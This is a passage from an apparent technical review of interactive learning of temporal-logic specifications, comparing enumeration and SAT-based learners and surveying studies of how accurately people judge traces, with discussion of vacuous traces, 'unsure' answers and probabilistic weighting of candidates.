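When Roy and Huang's learner took the shortcut of comparing only three rivals per round, the order of the rivals made a large difference to how many runs succeeded:

| Order of rivals | Unrestricted runs (of 100) | Environment runs (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| smallest first | 92 | 40 |
| most similar behaviour first | 64 | 40 |
| least similar behaviour first | 100 | 41 |
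| most even split first | 100 | 64 |

In every failed run, the learner stopped while other rivals could still have led to a question. Putting similar formulas first worked badly because the top three were often equivalent to the hypothesis. In Office world, where many formulas are equivalent, only 5 of 35 runs succeeded when the smallest rivals came first.

The shortcut saved little in return, at most 2.5 questions on average in unrestricted runs and 3.8 in environments.

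### Progression, automata and SAT

Roy and Huang also compared three implementations on the unrestricted targets. Two store the candidates as a list, and find distinguishing traces by formula progression in one case and with automata in the other. The third also uses progression, but represents the remaining candidates as the solutions of a SAT problem.

All three found every target, with about 16 labelled traces on average, so the choice affected the computer's work and not the user's. For targets of size 7, the results were:

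| | Progression | Automata | SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, formulas up to size 8 | 8.8 s | 9.9 s | 22.4 s |
| Memory, formulas up to size 8 | 0.7 GB | 0.7 GB | 0.5 GB |
| Time, formulas up to size 9 | 70 s | 70 s | 2 of 8 runs finished within 600 s |
| Memory, formulas up to size 9 | 3.5 GB | 3.9 GB | 0.6 GB |

The results for progression and automata at size 9 come from one run each. Using automata added little time because most comparisons ended in the pool of short traces.

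The SAT version had a different difficulty because the same formula can appear as many solutions, depending on how the encoding numbers its parts, and the learner has to exclude them one by one. Roy and Huang ran it eight times with a size limit of 9 and eight times with a limit of 10. Only two of the 16 runs finished, but the learner found a formula equivalent to the target in all 16. It spent the remaining time trying to show that no other candidate was left.

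### Generating candidates with a solver or by enumeration

Roy and Huang's enumeration was faster than their SAT version at every target size from 3 up, and about as fast at size 2. Gavran and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. They gave an enumerator 20 seconds per task and counted a success if the target appeared anywhere among the formulas that fit the examples. The enumerator found four of the ten targets when it tried smaller formulas first, and five when it also used the words of the command. LTLTalk's solver found eight, although it could keep only five candidates.

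The number of propositions explains part of the disagreement. Roy and Huang's targets use at most three. In LTLTalk, picking up a red circle from a tile with nothing else on it makes six propositions true, because the robot has picked one red item, one circle, one red circle, every red item, every circle and every red circle. The pattern F a ∧ F b can be filled in 9 ways with three propositions and 900 ways with 30. A pattern with four places for propositions can be filled in 81 ways with three and 810,000 ways with 30. An enumerator has to go through all of these. Of the four targets that LTLTalk's enumerator found by size, three involved no picking up and the fourth was the smallest of the ten.

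The language hints raised the success of LTLTalk's solver, which treats them as soft constraints, from 9 of 50 runs to 38. They raised the enumerator's success only from four of ten tasks to five. Without hints, the solver had a lower success rate than the enumerator, which suggests that it did better with hints because it made better use of them. The comparison is not exact, because the enumerator had the advantage of keeping more than five candidates.

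The two learners also have different solver requirements. LTLTalk adapts Neider and Gavran's search for a smallest formula and repeats it until it has five candidates. Roy and Huang's learner must account for every candidate before it can stop, and their SAT version was bad at listing all solutions.

Other differences explain less. A SAT encoding grows with the number of traces, and *Learning Finite Linear Temporal Logic Specifications with a Specialized Neural Operator* (2021) reports that an earlier SAT-based learner timed out on most formulas of length greater than three when it received 1,000 traces. That learner's designers had tested it with at most 40. LTLTalk started from a single demonstration and failures derived from it, and Roy and Huang's learner never used more than 32 traces on the unrestricted targets, so neither solver received a sample as large as 1,000 traces.

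The formulas were also closer in size than they appear from the figures, because LTLTalk counts "a before b" as a single operator. It gives "pick up a triangle before picking up another item" size 3, but the same formula written out as F(a ∧ X F b) has size 6 by Roy and Huang's measure.

In *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025) found that exponential growth makes it impractical to enumerate formulas much beyond size 8. Their tool, Bolt, learns a formula from a fixed set of accepted and rejected traces. When it reaches the limit of enumeration, it uses "and" and "or" to combine the formulas it already has. Roy and Huang saw the same growth, with 31.4 million formulas in a single run limited to size 9.

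To save memory, Bolt keeps only one of any group of formulas that agree at every step of every trace in the sample. A learner that asks questions could not safely do the same, because its next question might use a trace on which those formulas differ. Suppose the delivery robot's owner has accepted {pickup};{deliver} and rejected {pickup}. The formulas A = G(pickup → F deliver) and B = G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)) agree at every step of both traces, so Bolt would keep only one of them.

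A solver therefore seems better for finding a few candidates when there are many propositions, especially with hints, and enumeration seems better for keeping every candidate when there are few propositions. Confirming this would require running both methods on the same targets while increasing the number of propositions.

### How much balancing helps

The studies also seem to disagree about balanced traces. Mendoza and colleagues needed 2.52 times fewer traces for requirements with more than ten candidates, while Roy and Huang's "split" order reduced the average number of labelled traces by only 3%, from 16.2 to 15.7. Both averages include ten initial traces that no ordering of rivals could have avoided. Without those, the reduction is about 8%, from 6.2 to 5.7. In environments, the order made almost no difference.

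Balancing can save only as many questions as the method it replaces wastes. Roy and Huang's learner wasted few, since it already asked about as many as halving the set of generated formulas would require. LTLTalk also had little to gain, since it averaged 2.4 questions, the lowest possible average for five different, equally likely candidates. There was much more to gain in Mendoza and colleagues' experiment, where LTLTalk's method needed up to 93 traces, while perfect halving could separate even 1,000 candidates with ten.

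The candidate sets may explain why choosing pairs worked so much worse in ARTEMIS. Roy and Huang's set contains every small formula, so a trace that separates two of them will often divide the others into two large groups. ARTEMIS's candidates are readings of a single sentence, and two of them may differ in a detail that hardly affects the rest. The number of candidates each answer eliminated would test this explanation, but neither study reports it.

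Besides balancing, ARTEMIS had the advantage of splitting each requirement into fragments. Suppose a requirement has three fragments with five readings each, which makes 125 complete formulas. Comparing the complete formulas in pairs could take 124 questions. Comparing pairs within each fragment would take at most 12, and perfect halving within each fragment at most 9, so most of the reduction here comes from splitting. Mendoza and colleagues tested splitting and balancing only together, so 2.52 reflects both. Running LTLTalk's method on the fragments would separate the two effects.

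The way the language model generated candidates may have put LTLTalk's method at a disadvantage. The model listed the most likely formulas first, in batches of 50, and stopped once it had produced a plausible one, so the first plausible formula was always in the last batch. If the ranking followed this order, LTLTalk's method, which starts with the most likely pair, would often have reached the right formula late.

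Relying on a model's probabilities can cause problems in other settings too. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) deals with programs that contain neural networks, and chooses the question that would eliminate the most candidates if it got the least helpful answer. Using the networks' own probabilities to estimate which answer was likely worked less well in the experiments, and the paper suggests this is because networks can be confidently wrong.

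Roy and Huang's small improvement also doesn't rule out a larger one from the best balanced trace, since their "split" order considers only one trace per rival. The order mattered more when the learner compared only three rivals, raising the number of successful environment runs from 40 to 64. It brought forward rivals that differed from the hypothesis, which kept the learner from stopping too early.

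### When a person answers instead

None of these experiments shows how often a person would misread a trace. Even a small error rate matters, since one wrong verdict eliminates the target. Suppose a user judges each trace correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent. The chance of finishing without a mistake would then be:

| Traces in the session | Chance that every verdict is correct |
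|---|---|
| 11, the most for ARTEMIS | 57% |
| 16, about the average for Roy and Huang's unrestricted runs | 44% |
| 93, the most for LTLTalk's method in the ARTEMIS study | less than 1% |

With such a user, Roy and Huang's success rate on unrestricted targets would fall from 100% to around 44%. Roy and Huang leave human users and wrong labels to future work. Fatigue would make long sessions even less reliable, because the user would make more mistakes towards the end. The reduction from 93 traces to 11 may therefore matter more with people than with a simulated user, if people judge ARTEMIS's traces at least as accurately. These traces have fewer variables, which should make them easier to judge, but they also leave out the context of the fragment, which might make them harder to judge.

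Counting the questions a user answers also treats them all as equally difficult. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), which generates multiple-choice questions for choosing between candidate programs, weighs the number of candidates a question eliminates against the complexity of its wording, measured by features such as the number of logical conditions. A setting determines how much complexity counts, but experiments with simulated users cannot show which value is right, because a simulated user answers complicated questions as easily as simple ones.

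A target formula also accepts or rejects every trace, even one about which a person would have no opinion. Experts listed up to 64 plausible formulas for a single sentence in the ventilator requirements, but the simulated user followed one of them throughout. An engineer who found two of them reasonable might accept one trace that only the first allows and then another that only the second allows. Each answer would be defensible, but together they would eliminate both formulas.

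The studies also provide little evidence about what happens when the right formula is not on the list. Roy and Huang set their size limit so that the list always included it, and Mendoza and colleagues added it where it was missing. In LTLTalk's experiment, it was missing in 12 of the 50 runs. A real user might notice that the learned formula is wrong when the robot carries out the task, depending on the mistake. If LTLTalk wrongly requires the robot to collect two items in a fixed order, the robot will still bring both, and the user may notice only that it sometimes takes a longer route.

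## Studies of people judging traces

A simulated user never misreads a trace, but people do, and only a few studies show how often. In most of these studies, participants decided whether a trace satisfies a written formula, or whether a formula rules out every bad behaviour. In a session with distinguishing traces, the user instead decides whether one behaviour matches what they want, so accuracy in the studies may not predict accuracy in a session.

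### A hundred crowd workers

The closest match to a real session is an experiment that Danas and colleagues ran in 2019 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. A hundred workers each made 38 judgements about whether a robot's trajectory satisfied an English command. Other workers had written the commands after seeing trajectories that a hidden LTL formula accepted or rejected. Danas and colleagues used commands that those workers had found hard to write.

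The scores fell into two groups. Thirty-six workers scored below 68%, only one scored between 68% and 74%, and the rest scored higher. Danas and colleagues attribute the low scores to carelessness, because an earlier study by Kittur and others had estimated that about 40% of Mechanical Turk workers were disingenuous. They conclude that a genuine user would judge 75–100% of traces correctly.

There were probably two groups, although Danas and colleagues did not test this statistically. It is less clear that the low scorers were careless. About 98% of people who guess on 38 yes-or-no questions score below 68%, so the low group could consist of guessers. But a conscientious worker whose true accuracy was 65% would also score below 68% more often than not. Scores clustered around 50% would suggest guessing, while scores in the low 60s would suggest confusion. Response times or a few very easy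 questions would have been better evidence of carelessness than a rate taken from another study. Without them, the 75–100% range is partly circular, because it excludes people for scoring badly.

An earlier crowd study by the same group also casts doubt on carelessness as the whole explanation. In *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output* (2017), Danas, Nelson and colleagues accepted only workers with thousands of completed tasks and high approval ratings. The workers read a set of rules in English and classified small examples as obeying or breaking them. Many of the bad examples broke only the newest rule, so they looked nearly right, as distinguishing traces often do. About 40% of the workers still scored below the cut-offs, which the researchers chose after seeing the results.

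Other features of the 2019 experiment may have made people seem less accurate than they are. The workers were judging somebody else's command, and many commented that they would have worded it differently. The hidden formula determined the right answer, so if a command described its formula badly, a worker who read the command sensibly could be marked wrong.

### From 80% to 94–99%

Danas and colleagues also estimate that asking users about traces would raise the share of commands the robot understands from about 80% to 94–99%. They combined results from separate tests of the translator, the solver and the crowd workers, and did not measure the increase directly.

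The estimate matches a calculation from the translation rankings. The right formula is among the top ten translations for about 99% of commands. If users recover it for 75% to 100% of the 19% of commands where it is on the list but not first, the total is between 94% and 99%.

This calculation assumes that users make mistakes only when the top translation is wrong. But the robot cannot detect which translations are wrong, so it would have to ask about correct ones too, and a mistaken answer could replace a correct translation with a wrong one. If users picked the right trace 75% of the time for every command, the robot would end up with the right formula for about 74% of commands, which is worse than not asking. Asking would help only if users picked correctly more than about 81% of the time.

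Accuracy on single yes-or-no judgements also differs from accuracy in picking one trace out of ten. Someone who judges each trace correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, has a 35% chance of judging all ten correctly. Seeing the traces side by side might help, but the workers judged them one at a time.

### Judging a trace against a formula

*Little Tricky Logic* and its successor, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, compare how well the same people judge whether a trace satisfies a formula, describe a formula in English, and write a formula from an English description. For the first study, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues surveyed students on a logic course and researchers who already knew LTL. For the second, Greenman and colleagues surveyed artificial intelligence students who had learned LTLf, attendees of a symposium on finite-trace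 logics, and embedded-systems students who were new to temporal logic.

| Group | Wrong on traces | Wrong describing formulas | Wrong writing formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First study** | | | |
| 57 logic students | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 3% | 15% | 28% |
| 11 logic students, thinking aloud | 14% | 24% | 47% |
| **Second study** | | | |
| 22 AI students, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 AI students, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
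| 24 symposium respondents | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 beginners, before a lecture | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 beginners, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The trace figures for the first study count the errors that the researchers traced to a misconception, as a share of all answers.

Every group did best on traces, but part of the advantage comes from the yes-or-no format. Someone who guesses whether a trace satisfies a formula will be right half the time, while a random attempt at writing a formula will almost never succeed. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed, the beginners' 27% error rate would mean that they didn't know the answer to 54% of the trace questions, which is slightly worse than their 48% error rate for describing formulas. For the AI students of 2023, the same correction gives only 4%, compared with a 16% error rate for describing formulas. Judging traces therefore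 seems easier than reading formulas for people trained in the logic, but the evidence is much weaker for beginners. The comparison is rough because the questions differed between tasks and some people believe their wrong answers rather than guessing.

Some of these errors would not matter in a session with distinguishing traces. In the first study, the largest group of trace errors came from treating "Red until Blue" as satisfied when the red light stays on and the blue light never comes on, although LTL's U requires the blue light to come on eventually. In a session, a person who wants the weaker rule would be right to accept such a trace, because they are judging the behaviour and not the operator.

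### A tendency to say yes

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann reanalysed the trace answers from *Little Tricky Logic*. They found that people had more trouble recognising a trace that violates a formula than one that satisfies it. Students who thought aloud did not give significantly more right answers than wrong ones on violating traces.

If people have the same tendency when they judge behaviour against their own wishes, asking more questions about the same pair of specifications will not cancel out the errors. The delivery robot's owner is choosing between A = G(pickup → F deliver) and the stricter B = G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)). Every trace that separates them satisfies A and violates B, so an owner who leans towards "yes" will end up with A too often.

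### Judging a formula without a trace

Siu and colleagues' main experiment tested whether people can check an STL specification by reading it. The 62 participants included members of the general public and experts in formal methods. Each saw 30 starting positions in a capture-the-flag game on a grid, with a specification that restricted the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it.

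On average, participants were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The specification appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were not the only difficulty. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, although the 13 participants who knew the field well were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

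Participants were mostly right when the specification was safe, but mostly wrong when it allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. A distinguishing trace would avoid this mistake because the computer searches and the person only has to recognise a bad outcome.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether people do better when they construct examples themselves. Fifty-five people completed the study, and each was asked to judge ten specifications for a simpler game, in which an agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without getting too close to an opponent. A control group only read the specifications. Two other groups also had to draw trajectories. They had to draw three winning trajectories before answering that a specification was safe, or one losing trajectory before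 answering that it was not. In one of these groups, a program checked each trajectory against the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| drawing trajectories, no checks | 66% | 36 minutes |
| drawing trajectories, with checks | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, so drawing examples roughly doubled the time for no clear benefit. The overall accuracy of 65% is not directly comparable with the 45% in the earlier study, because guessing between two answers already gives 50%. Hurley and colleagues also did not analyze the results of eight people who gave up.

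When nobody checked the trajectories, 34% of them broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. For unsafe specifications, wrong answers came with valid trajectories more often than right answers did. Some people reached the right answer with the wrong evidence, since a person could correctly suspect a flaw but draw a losing trajectory that the specification ruled out.

Hurley and colleagues suggest having software find edge cases and show them to people, including trajectories that only just satisfy the specification. A solver that generates distinguishing traces does something similar. The Hurley experiment supports leaving the search to software, but it does not show how accurately people would judge the cases it finds.

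### How the display affects people

The first round of trace questions in *Little Tricky Logic* showed each step as a set of letters, such as {R,G} for red and green lights. Greenman and colleagues found identifiable confusion about this notation in 13 answers, equivalent to 23% of the class. They later switched to pictures joined by arrows. The students who thought aloud saw pictures of a train and made trace errors at about the same rate as the earlier class did with text, 14% compared with 12%. This comparison cannot show whether the pictures helped, because it included only 11 think-aloud students and their setting was different.

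The choice of example may matter more than how it is drawn. In their 2017 study, Danas and colleagues had students on a logic course write a model of reference counting, which programs use to free memory they no longer need. Reference counting can fail when pieces of memory refer to each other in a cycle, so the students then had to add a rule excluding every such cycle. Thirty-five students saw only minimal counterexamples, which contain no unnecessary facts, and 25 saw only maximal ones.

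| Outcome | Minimal | Maximal |
|---|---|---|
| switched back to ordinary output | 28 | 10 |
| excluded all cycles | 3 | 2 |
| excluded only self-references | 3 | 5 |
| proposed an irrelevant change | 1 | 8 |

The simplest cycle is a piece of memory that refers to itself, so the minimal examples drew attention to that special case. The maximal examples also contained longer cycles, but the self-references were easier to see. So many students switched back that it is impossible to tell from the numbers which kind of example is better. The frustration is still a useful finding, because both kinds had a clear mathematical justification. *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research* reports a series of crowd studies in which minimal counterexamples likewise helped in some cases and did harm in others.

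These students were repairing a model, which is harder than accepting or rejecting an example. But a user who sees the shortest distinguishing trace could make a similar mistake. After rejecting {pickup, deliver}, the robot's owner might think they had also settled the question of extra pickups, although that trace contains only one pickup.

Danas and colleagues also compared two kinds of highlighting that explain why something is impossible. An unsatisfiable core marks rules that contradict one another, while provenance marks the rules that force a particular fact in one example. Among students, 79% of those who saw a core chose the right repair, compared with 66% of those who saw provenance. Crowd workers had a different task, which was to name the rule that forbade a situation, and they did better with provenance:

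| Rules about | Right with a core | Right with provenance |
|---|---|---|
| an address book | 18% | 54% |
| a grade book | 43% | 73% |

These workers had all passed the training stage. In the address book task, the provenance highlighted only one rule, but 46% still blamed a different one, and some of their comments indicate that they did so deliberately. Highlighting the steps that make a trace acceptable or unacceptable may therefore help some people, but it does not reliably prevent misreadings.

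### What counted as the right answer

In all of these studies, the researchers supplied the goal:

| Study | What people judged | What decided the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Danas and colleagues, 2019 | a trajectory against another person's command | the formula behind the command |
| Greenman and colleagues, both studies | a trace against a formula | the meaning of LTL or LTLf |
| Siu and colleagues | everything a specification allows | the rules of a game |
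| Hurley and colleagues | everything a specification allows | the rules of a game |

Assigning participants a goal lets researchers score their judgments, but it adds a source of error because participants must first understand somebody else's intention. People judging their own robot would not have that problem, but they might not have thought through what they want, and researchers would have no correct answers to score against. Researchers could instead show people the same trace twice to see whether they judge it the same way, or let them watch the finished robot and see whether they object.

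### A complete loop tested with people

For LTLTalk and ARTEMIS, a program answered the questions instead of a person, and Danas and colleagues never combined their parts into a working system. The 2026 study *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, by Prasad, Austen and colleagues, had people judge computed distinguishing traces in a complete loop. They built a tool called PICK and tested it on LTL, access-control policies, and regular expressions (patterns that describe text).

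PICK starts with about four candidates and merges any that are equivalent. It then shows the user distinguishing examples, two at a time. The user accepts or rejects each example, or marks it as unsure. *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output* (Dyer, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) had also studied how many examples to show at once.

PICK eliminates a candidate after two answers count against it, and a candidate can win only if the user has accepted at least one example that it accepts. Prasad and colleagues originally eliminated candidates after one contrary answer, but in pilot studies with regular expressions, large shares of participants eliminated every candidate. This happened noticeably less often under the two-answer rule. The results suggest that people's verdicts are often inconsistent with every candidate, even when the list is short and the examples are small.

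In the main studies, people chose more accurately with PICK than by inspecting the candidates directly, for both regular expressions and access-control policies. For LTL, novices using PICK did as well as participants with training in the field. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the novices knew essentially no LTL and only classified traces, and that the candidates came from earlier respondents' answers.

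This is the best evidence so far that people who cannot read temporal logic can choose between formulas by judging traces. The LTL result is less direct than the other two because it compares people with different training, rather than similar people with and without traces. The candidates also represented known human confusions, so the result may not apply to the hundreds of machine-generated readings in ARTEMIS or the millions of formulas in Roy and Huang's learner.

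The participants also worked on problems the researchers had set. Prasad and colleagues expect that someone with a stake in the outcome may spend more time on each example and notice finer distinctions. No published study appears to have tested this by having engineers or robot owners use computed distinguishing traces to settle their own temporal requirements.

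## Traces that yield no informative answer

When the delivery robot's owner accepts or rejects a trace, the learner treats the verdict as a choice between two formulas. But the owner judged only one behaviour, and may have done so for reasons unrelated to how the formulas differ. In that case, the learner deletes a candidate without real evidence, even though the solver worked correctly.

### When nothing happens

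Suppose the owner wants A = G(pickup → F deliver), and the rival is F deliver, which requires only one delivery, whatever the robot picks up. The shortest trace that separates them is {}, in which the robot does nothing for one step. It satisfies A vacuously, because A requires a delivery only after a pickup. An owner who wants deliveries may well reject a trace in which the robot stands still. The learner would then delete A and keep F deliver, which lets the robot collect ten objects and deliver one.

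Model checking has the same problem. A chip may pass the test "every request gets an answer" only because the model never produces a request. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* builds on a method by Beer and colleagues that detects such cases and generates interesting witnesses, which are runs that satisfy the specification non-vacuously. The check replaces part of the formula with something stricter. In A, replacing F deliver with "false" leaves G ¬pickup. The idle trace satisfies that too, so the delivery requirement made no difference. An interesting witness must satisfy A and violate G ¬pickup, which amounts to

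A ∧ F pickup.

A model checker can find a witness by trying to prove that no run satisfies this formula, since any counterexample is a run that satisfies it. *LASA* (2025), which uses language models to write security properties for chips, draws on the same theorems.

A learner can add F pickup as a constraint when it searches for a distinguishing trace. If the robot starts empty-handed and holds one object at a time, the shortest such trace is {pickup};{deliver};{pickup}. This trace satisfies F deliver but violates A, because the second object is never delivered.

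The extra condition should be a soft constraint, because the idle case is sometimes the one that matters. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers do not regard every vacuity as a problem. If the rival to A is A plus a requirement of at least one pickup, only traces without a pickup can separate the two. The tool could then ask the user whether the robot may stay idle on a day with no orders.

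### When the trace ends too early

The trace {pickup};{deliver};{pickup} has a different weakness because it ends while the robot is still holding the second object. The owner may think the robot is about to deliver it and accept the trace as "fine so far". The learner would then delete A, the formula the owner wants.

Formula progression can detect whether a violation depends on where the trace ends. If progressing the violated formula through the whole trace leaves "false", no continuation could repair the violation. For example, progressing B = G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)) through {pickup};{pickup};{deliver} leaves "false" because the second pickup violates B. If any other formula remains, the violation depends on the trace ending where it does.

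A tool could prefer traces with irreparable violations, but A has none, because one more delivery always satisfies it. The display must therefore show clearly that the trace has ended, for example by adding a few idle steps and the caption "end of the shift". The extra steps don't change either formula's verdict here.

### When something else is wrong

Suppose the traces also record whether the robot leaves a fire door open. A and B do not mention the door, so the solver may choose either value. If the robot leaves the door open in {pickup};{pickup};{deliver}, the owner may reject the trace for that reason, and the learner will count the rejection as evidence against A.

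If the owner has already said that the door must stay closed, the learner can hold that requirement fixed. With K = G ¬door_open, it searches for a trace that satisfies

((A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ B)) ∧ K.

A rule against unlikely traces has the same form, but a failed search means something different here. If no trace satisfies this formula, "K and A" accepts exactly the same traces as "K and B". The owner wants K anyway, so there is no need to ask them to choose between A and B.

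For faults that nobody has mentioned yet, the tool can show a matched pair, which consists of a control trace that both formulas accept and a copy with one change that separates them. If the robot has a basket, {pickup};{deliver};{pickup};{deliver} can serve as the control. Removing the first delivery gives a trace that A accepts and B rejects. The two verdicts together are easier to interpret:

| Control | Changed trace | Likely meaning |
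|---|---|---|
| accept | accept | the missing delivery is allowed, so delete B |
| accept | reject | the missing delivery is the fault, so delete A |
| reject | either | the owner objects to something else, so keep both |

A SAT solver can build the pair of traces by using two copies of the trace variables and minimising the number of values that differ. The user then has to judge two traces instead of one.

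### When the owner has no opinion yet

Suppose a customer cancels an order after the robot has collected the object. A still requires a delivery, while G(pickup → F(deliver ∨ cancel)) does not. The trace {pickup};{cancel} therefore separates the formulas, but an owner who has never thought about cancellations has to make up a policy to classify it, and may classify it differently another day.

Studies of moral judgement show this kind of instability. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) describes an experiment by Boerstler and colleagues in which participants chose who should receive a kidney. Participants saw the same six comparisons in every session. For some of these, 10–18% of answers differed from the participant's majority choice, and answers varied more when participants found the comparison difficult. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) also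 found that answers were less stable for harder scenarios. The owner of a parcel robot rarely faces such dilemmas and so may answer more consistently, but no one seems to have measured this for temporal requirements.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish two reasons for indecision. People may be indifferent because the choice affects nothing they care about, or conflicted because two of their priorities favor different answers. An owner might be indifferent about which of two identical parcels the robot fetches first, but conflicted about whether it should cross a wet floor to meet a deadline. If the owner is indifferent, the learner can keep either formula. If the owner is conflicted, the owner needs to decide, and a forced "yes" or "no" hides that they have not done so.

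### When both candidates are wrong

When the owner wants C = G(pickup → F X deliver) but the list contains only A and B, the trace that the learner happens to show determines which wrong formula survives:

| Trace | Correct answer | Formula left |
|---|---|---|
| {pickup, deliver} | reject | B |
| {pickup};{pickup};{deliver} | accept | A |

Either session would end after one correct answer, with no indication of a problem. If the learner showed both traces, the answers would eliminate both candidates and reveal that the list was incomplete. It is therefore worth asking about a second trace for the last surviving pair, although this will not expose every incomplete list.

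Some priorities cannot be expressed in LTL because an LTL formula is evaluated on one run at a time. For example, an owner may want the robot to serve two departments equally often over a month of separate runs. Flanigan and Si call such priorities inseparable and prove that, in the strongest cases, questions about individual situations cannot reveal that the priority exists.

### How much an answer is worth

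Information theory gives a way to measure what these problems cost. One bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely alternatives. If the owner's answer points to the right formula with probability q, it provides

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits, assuming that errors are equally likely in both directions.

| Chance that the answer points to the right formula | Information |
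|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 95% | 0.71 bit |
| 90% | 0.53 bit |
| 75% | 0.19 bit |
| 60% | 0.03 bit |
| 50% | none |

An answer's value drops much faster than its accuracy. At 75% accuracy, the lower end of the range that Danas and colleagues estimated for real users, it takes more than five answers to provide as much information as one perfectly reliable answer. At 50%, the owner's answer provides no more information than a coin toss, however well the trace separates the formulas.

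A learner that permanently deletes candidates treats every answer as correct. If each answer independently has a 75% chance of being correct, the chance of no error is 42% (0.75³) after three questions and 4% after 11, the most that ARTEMIS needed for any requirement.

### Letting people say "unsure"

Suppose an owner knows the answers to half of the questions and has no idea about the rest. If the tool requires a verdict, the owner guesses on the second half, so 75% of the answers are right and each provides 0.19 bit on average. If the owner can answer "unsure" instead, half of the questions provide a full bit and the rest provide none, for an average of 0.5 bit. The average is higher because the learner no longer has to allow for guesses among the verdicts.

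Flanigan and Si found a similar benefit in simulations, where reports of indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn preferences accurately, even when the simulated people did not say whether they were indifferent or conflicted. In *L\*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) also got better results by allowing the answer "unsure", although a language model answered their questions. Their learner ignores such answers and randomly picks another trace on which two candidate automata disagree.

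The random choice matters because it can produce a different trace after an "unsure" answer. Roy and Huang's search always returns the same shortest trace for a given pair, so a learner using it would have to exclude that trace and search for another. "Unsure" answers also eliminate no formulas, so the guarantee of at most n − 1 questions no longer holds. If the owner is unsure about every trace that separates two formulas, the session has to end with both remaining.

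*Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026) studies problems with several acceptable solutions. The teacher, a program, answers "don't know" when some of these solutions accept a sequence and others reject it, so the learner may accept or reject it. The teacher can also supply conditional facts such as "if this sequence is acceptable, so is that one". A robot's owner could likewise say, "I don't know whether it may carry three objects at once, but if it may, it may carry two". The learner could then rule out every formula that allows three but not two.

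### Weighing candidates instead of deleting them

A learner can also keep every candidate and adjust the candidates' probabilities. After each answer, it multiplies a formula's probability by q if the formula agrees with the answer and by 1 − q if it doesn't, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With q = 75%, each answer makes the formulas that agree with it three times as likely relative to the others.

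In the earlier deadline example, the owner wants a delivery within 6 steps but wrongly rejects one at step 5, which permanently deletes N = 6. If the learner instead starts with equal weights for N = 1 to 8, N = 6 can recover:

| Answer | N = 1 to 4, each | N = 5 | N = 6 | N = 7 and 8, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| rejects step 5 (wrong) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| accepts step 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
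| rejects step 7 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| accepts step 5 | 9 | 9 | 27 | 9 |

N = 6 now has 27 of the 90 points, or 30%, and every other deadline has 10%, so the learner needs more questions before it can stop. Even with two candidates, reaching about 99% confidence at this accuracy takes a lead of four answers, which requires about eight questions on average. PICK eliminates a candidate only after two contrary answers, which is a simpler compromise.

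Repeating a question helps only if the errors are independent. If an owner judges the same trace three times and is right 75% of the time, the majority verdict is right 84% of the time. But Greenman and colleagues distinguish a mistake, which may come from tiredness or a slip of the hand, from a misconception, a wrong idea about the topic. An owner who reads {pickup, deliver} as two events in quick succession will misjudge it however often it appears. After four such answers, a learner that assumes independent errors would assign about 99% probability to the wrong formula. Owners may also remember their first verdict and repeat it. A different trace that tests the same point is therefore a better check than the same trace again.

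### Choosing questions that people can answer

A balanced trace is the best choice only if the user judges all traces equally well. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that learns a person's preferences by asking which of two movements they like better. One popular method, volume removal, picks the question expected to rule out the most hypotheses. Bıyık and colleagues point out that a robot using this method might ask whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which few people could tell apart. They also prove that showing two identical movements gets the highest possible score under this method, although the answer would reveal nothing.

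Their alternative chooses the question with the largest value of

(learner's uncertainty about the answer) − (person's own uncertainty about the answer),

where both terms are measured in bits. The second term is an average over everything the person might want. The best question is one whose answer the learner can't predict but the person finds obvious. With two equally likely formulas, this reduces to the measure in the table above.

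Applied to traces, the rule can prefer one that splits the candidates unevenly. Suppose there are eight equally likely candidates. Four accept a long, confusing trace that the owner would judge correctly only 60% of the time, and two accept a short trace that the owner would judge correctly 95% of the time. The long trace splits the candidates evenly but provides only 0.03 bit of information, while the short one provides 0.56 bit. ARTEMIS's rule would choose the long trace because it only counts candidates.

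Bıyık and colleagues tested their rule with 15 people on simulated tasks and 12 people on a Fetch robot, a mobile base with an arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, and participants rated the new method's questions as easier on average in every task. In the driving and throwing simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. In simulations with artificial users, an "About Equal" option further reduced wrong answers, but the study with people did not include it.

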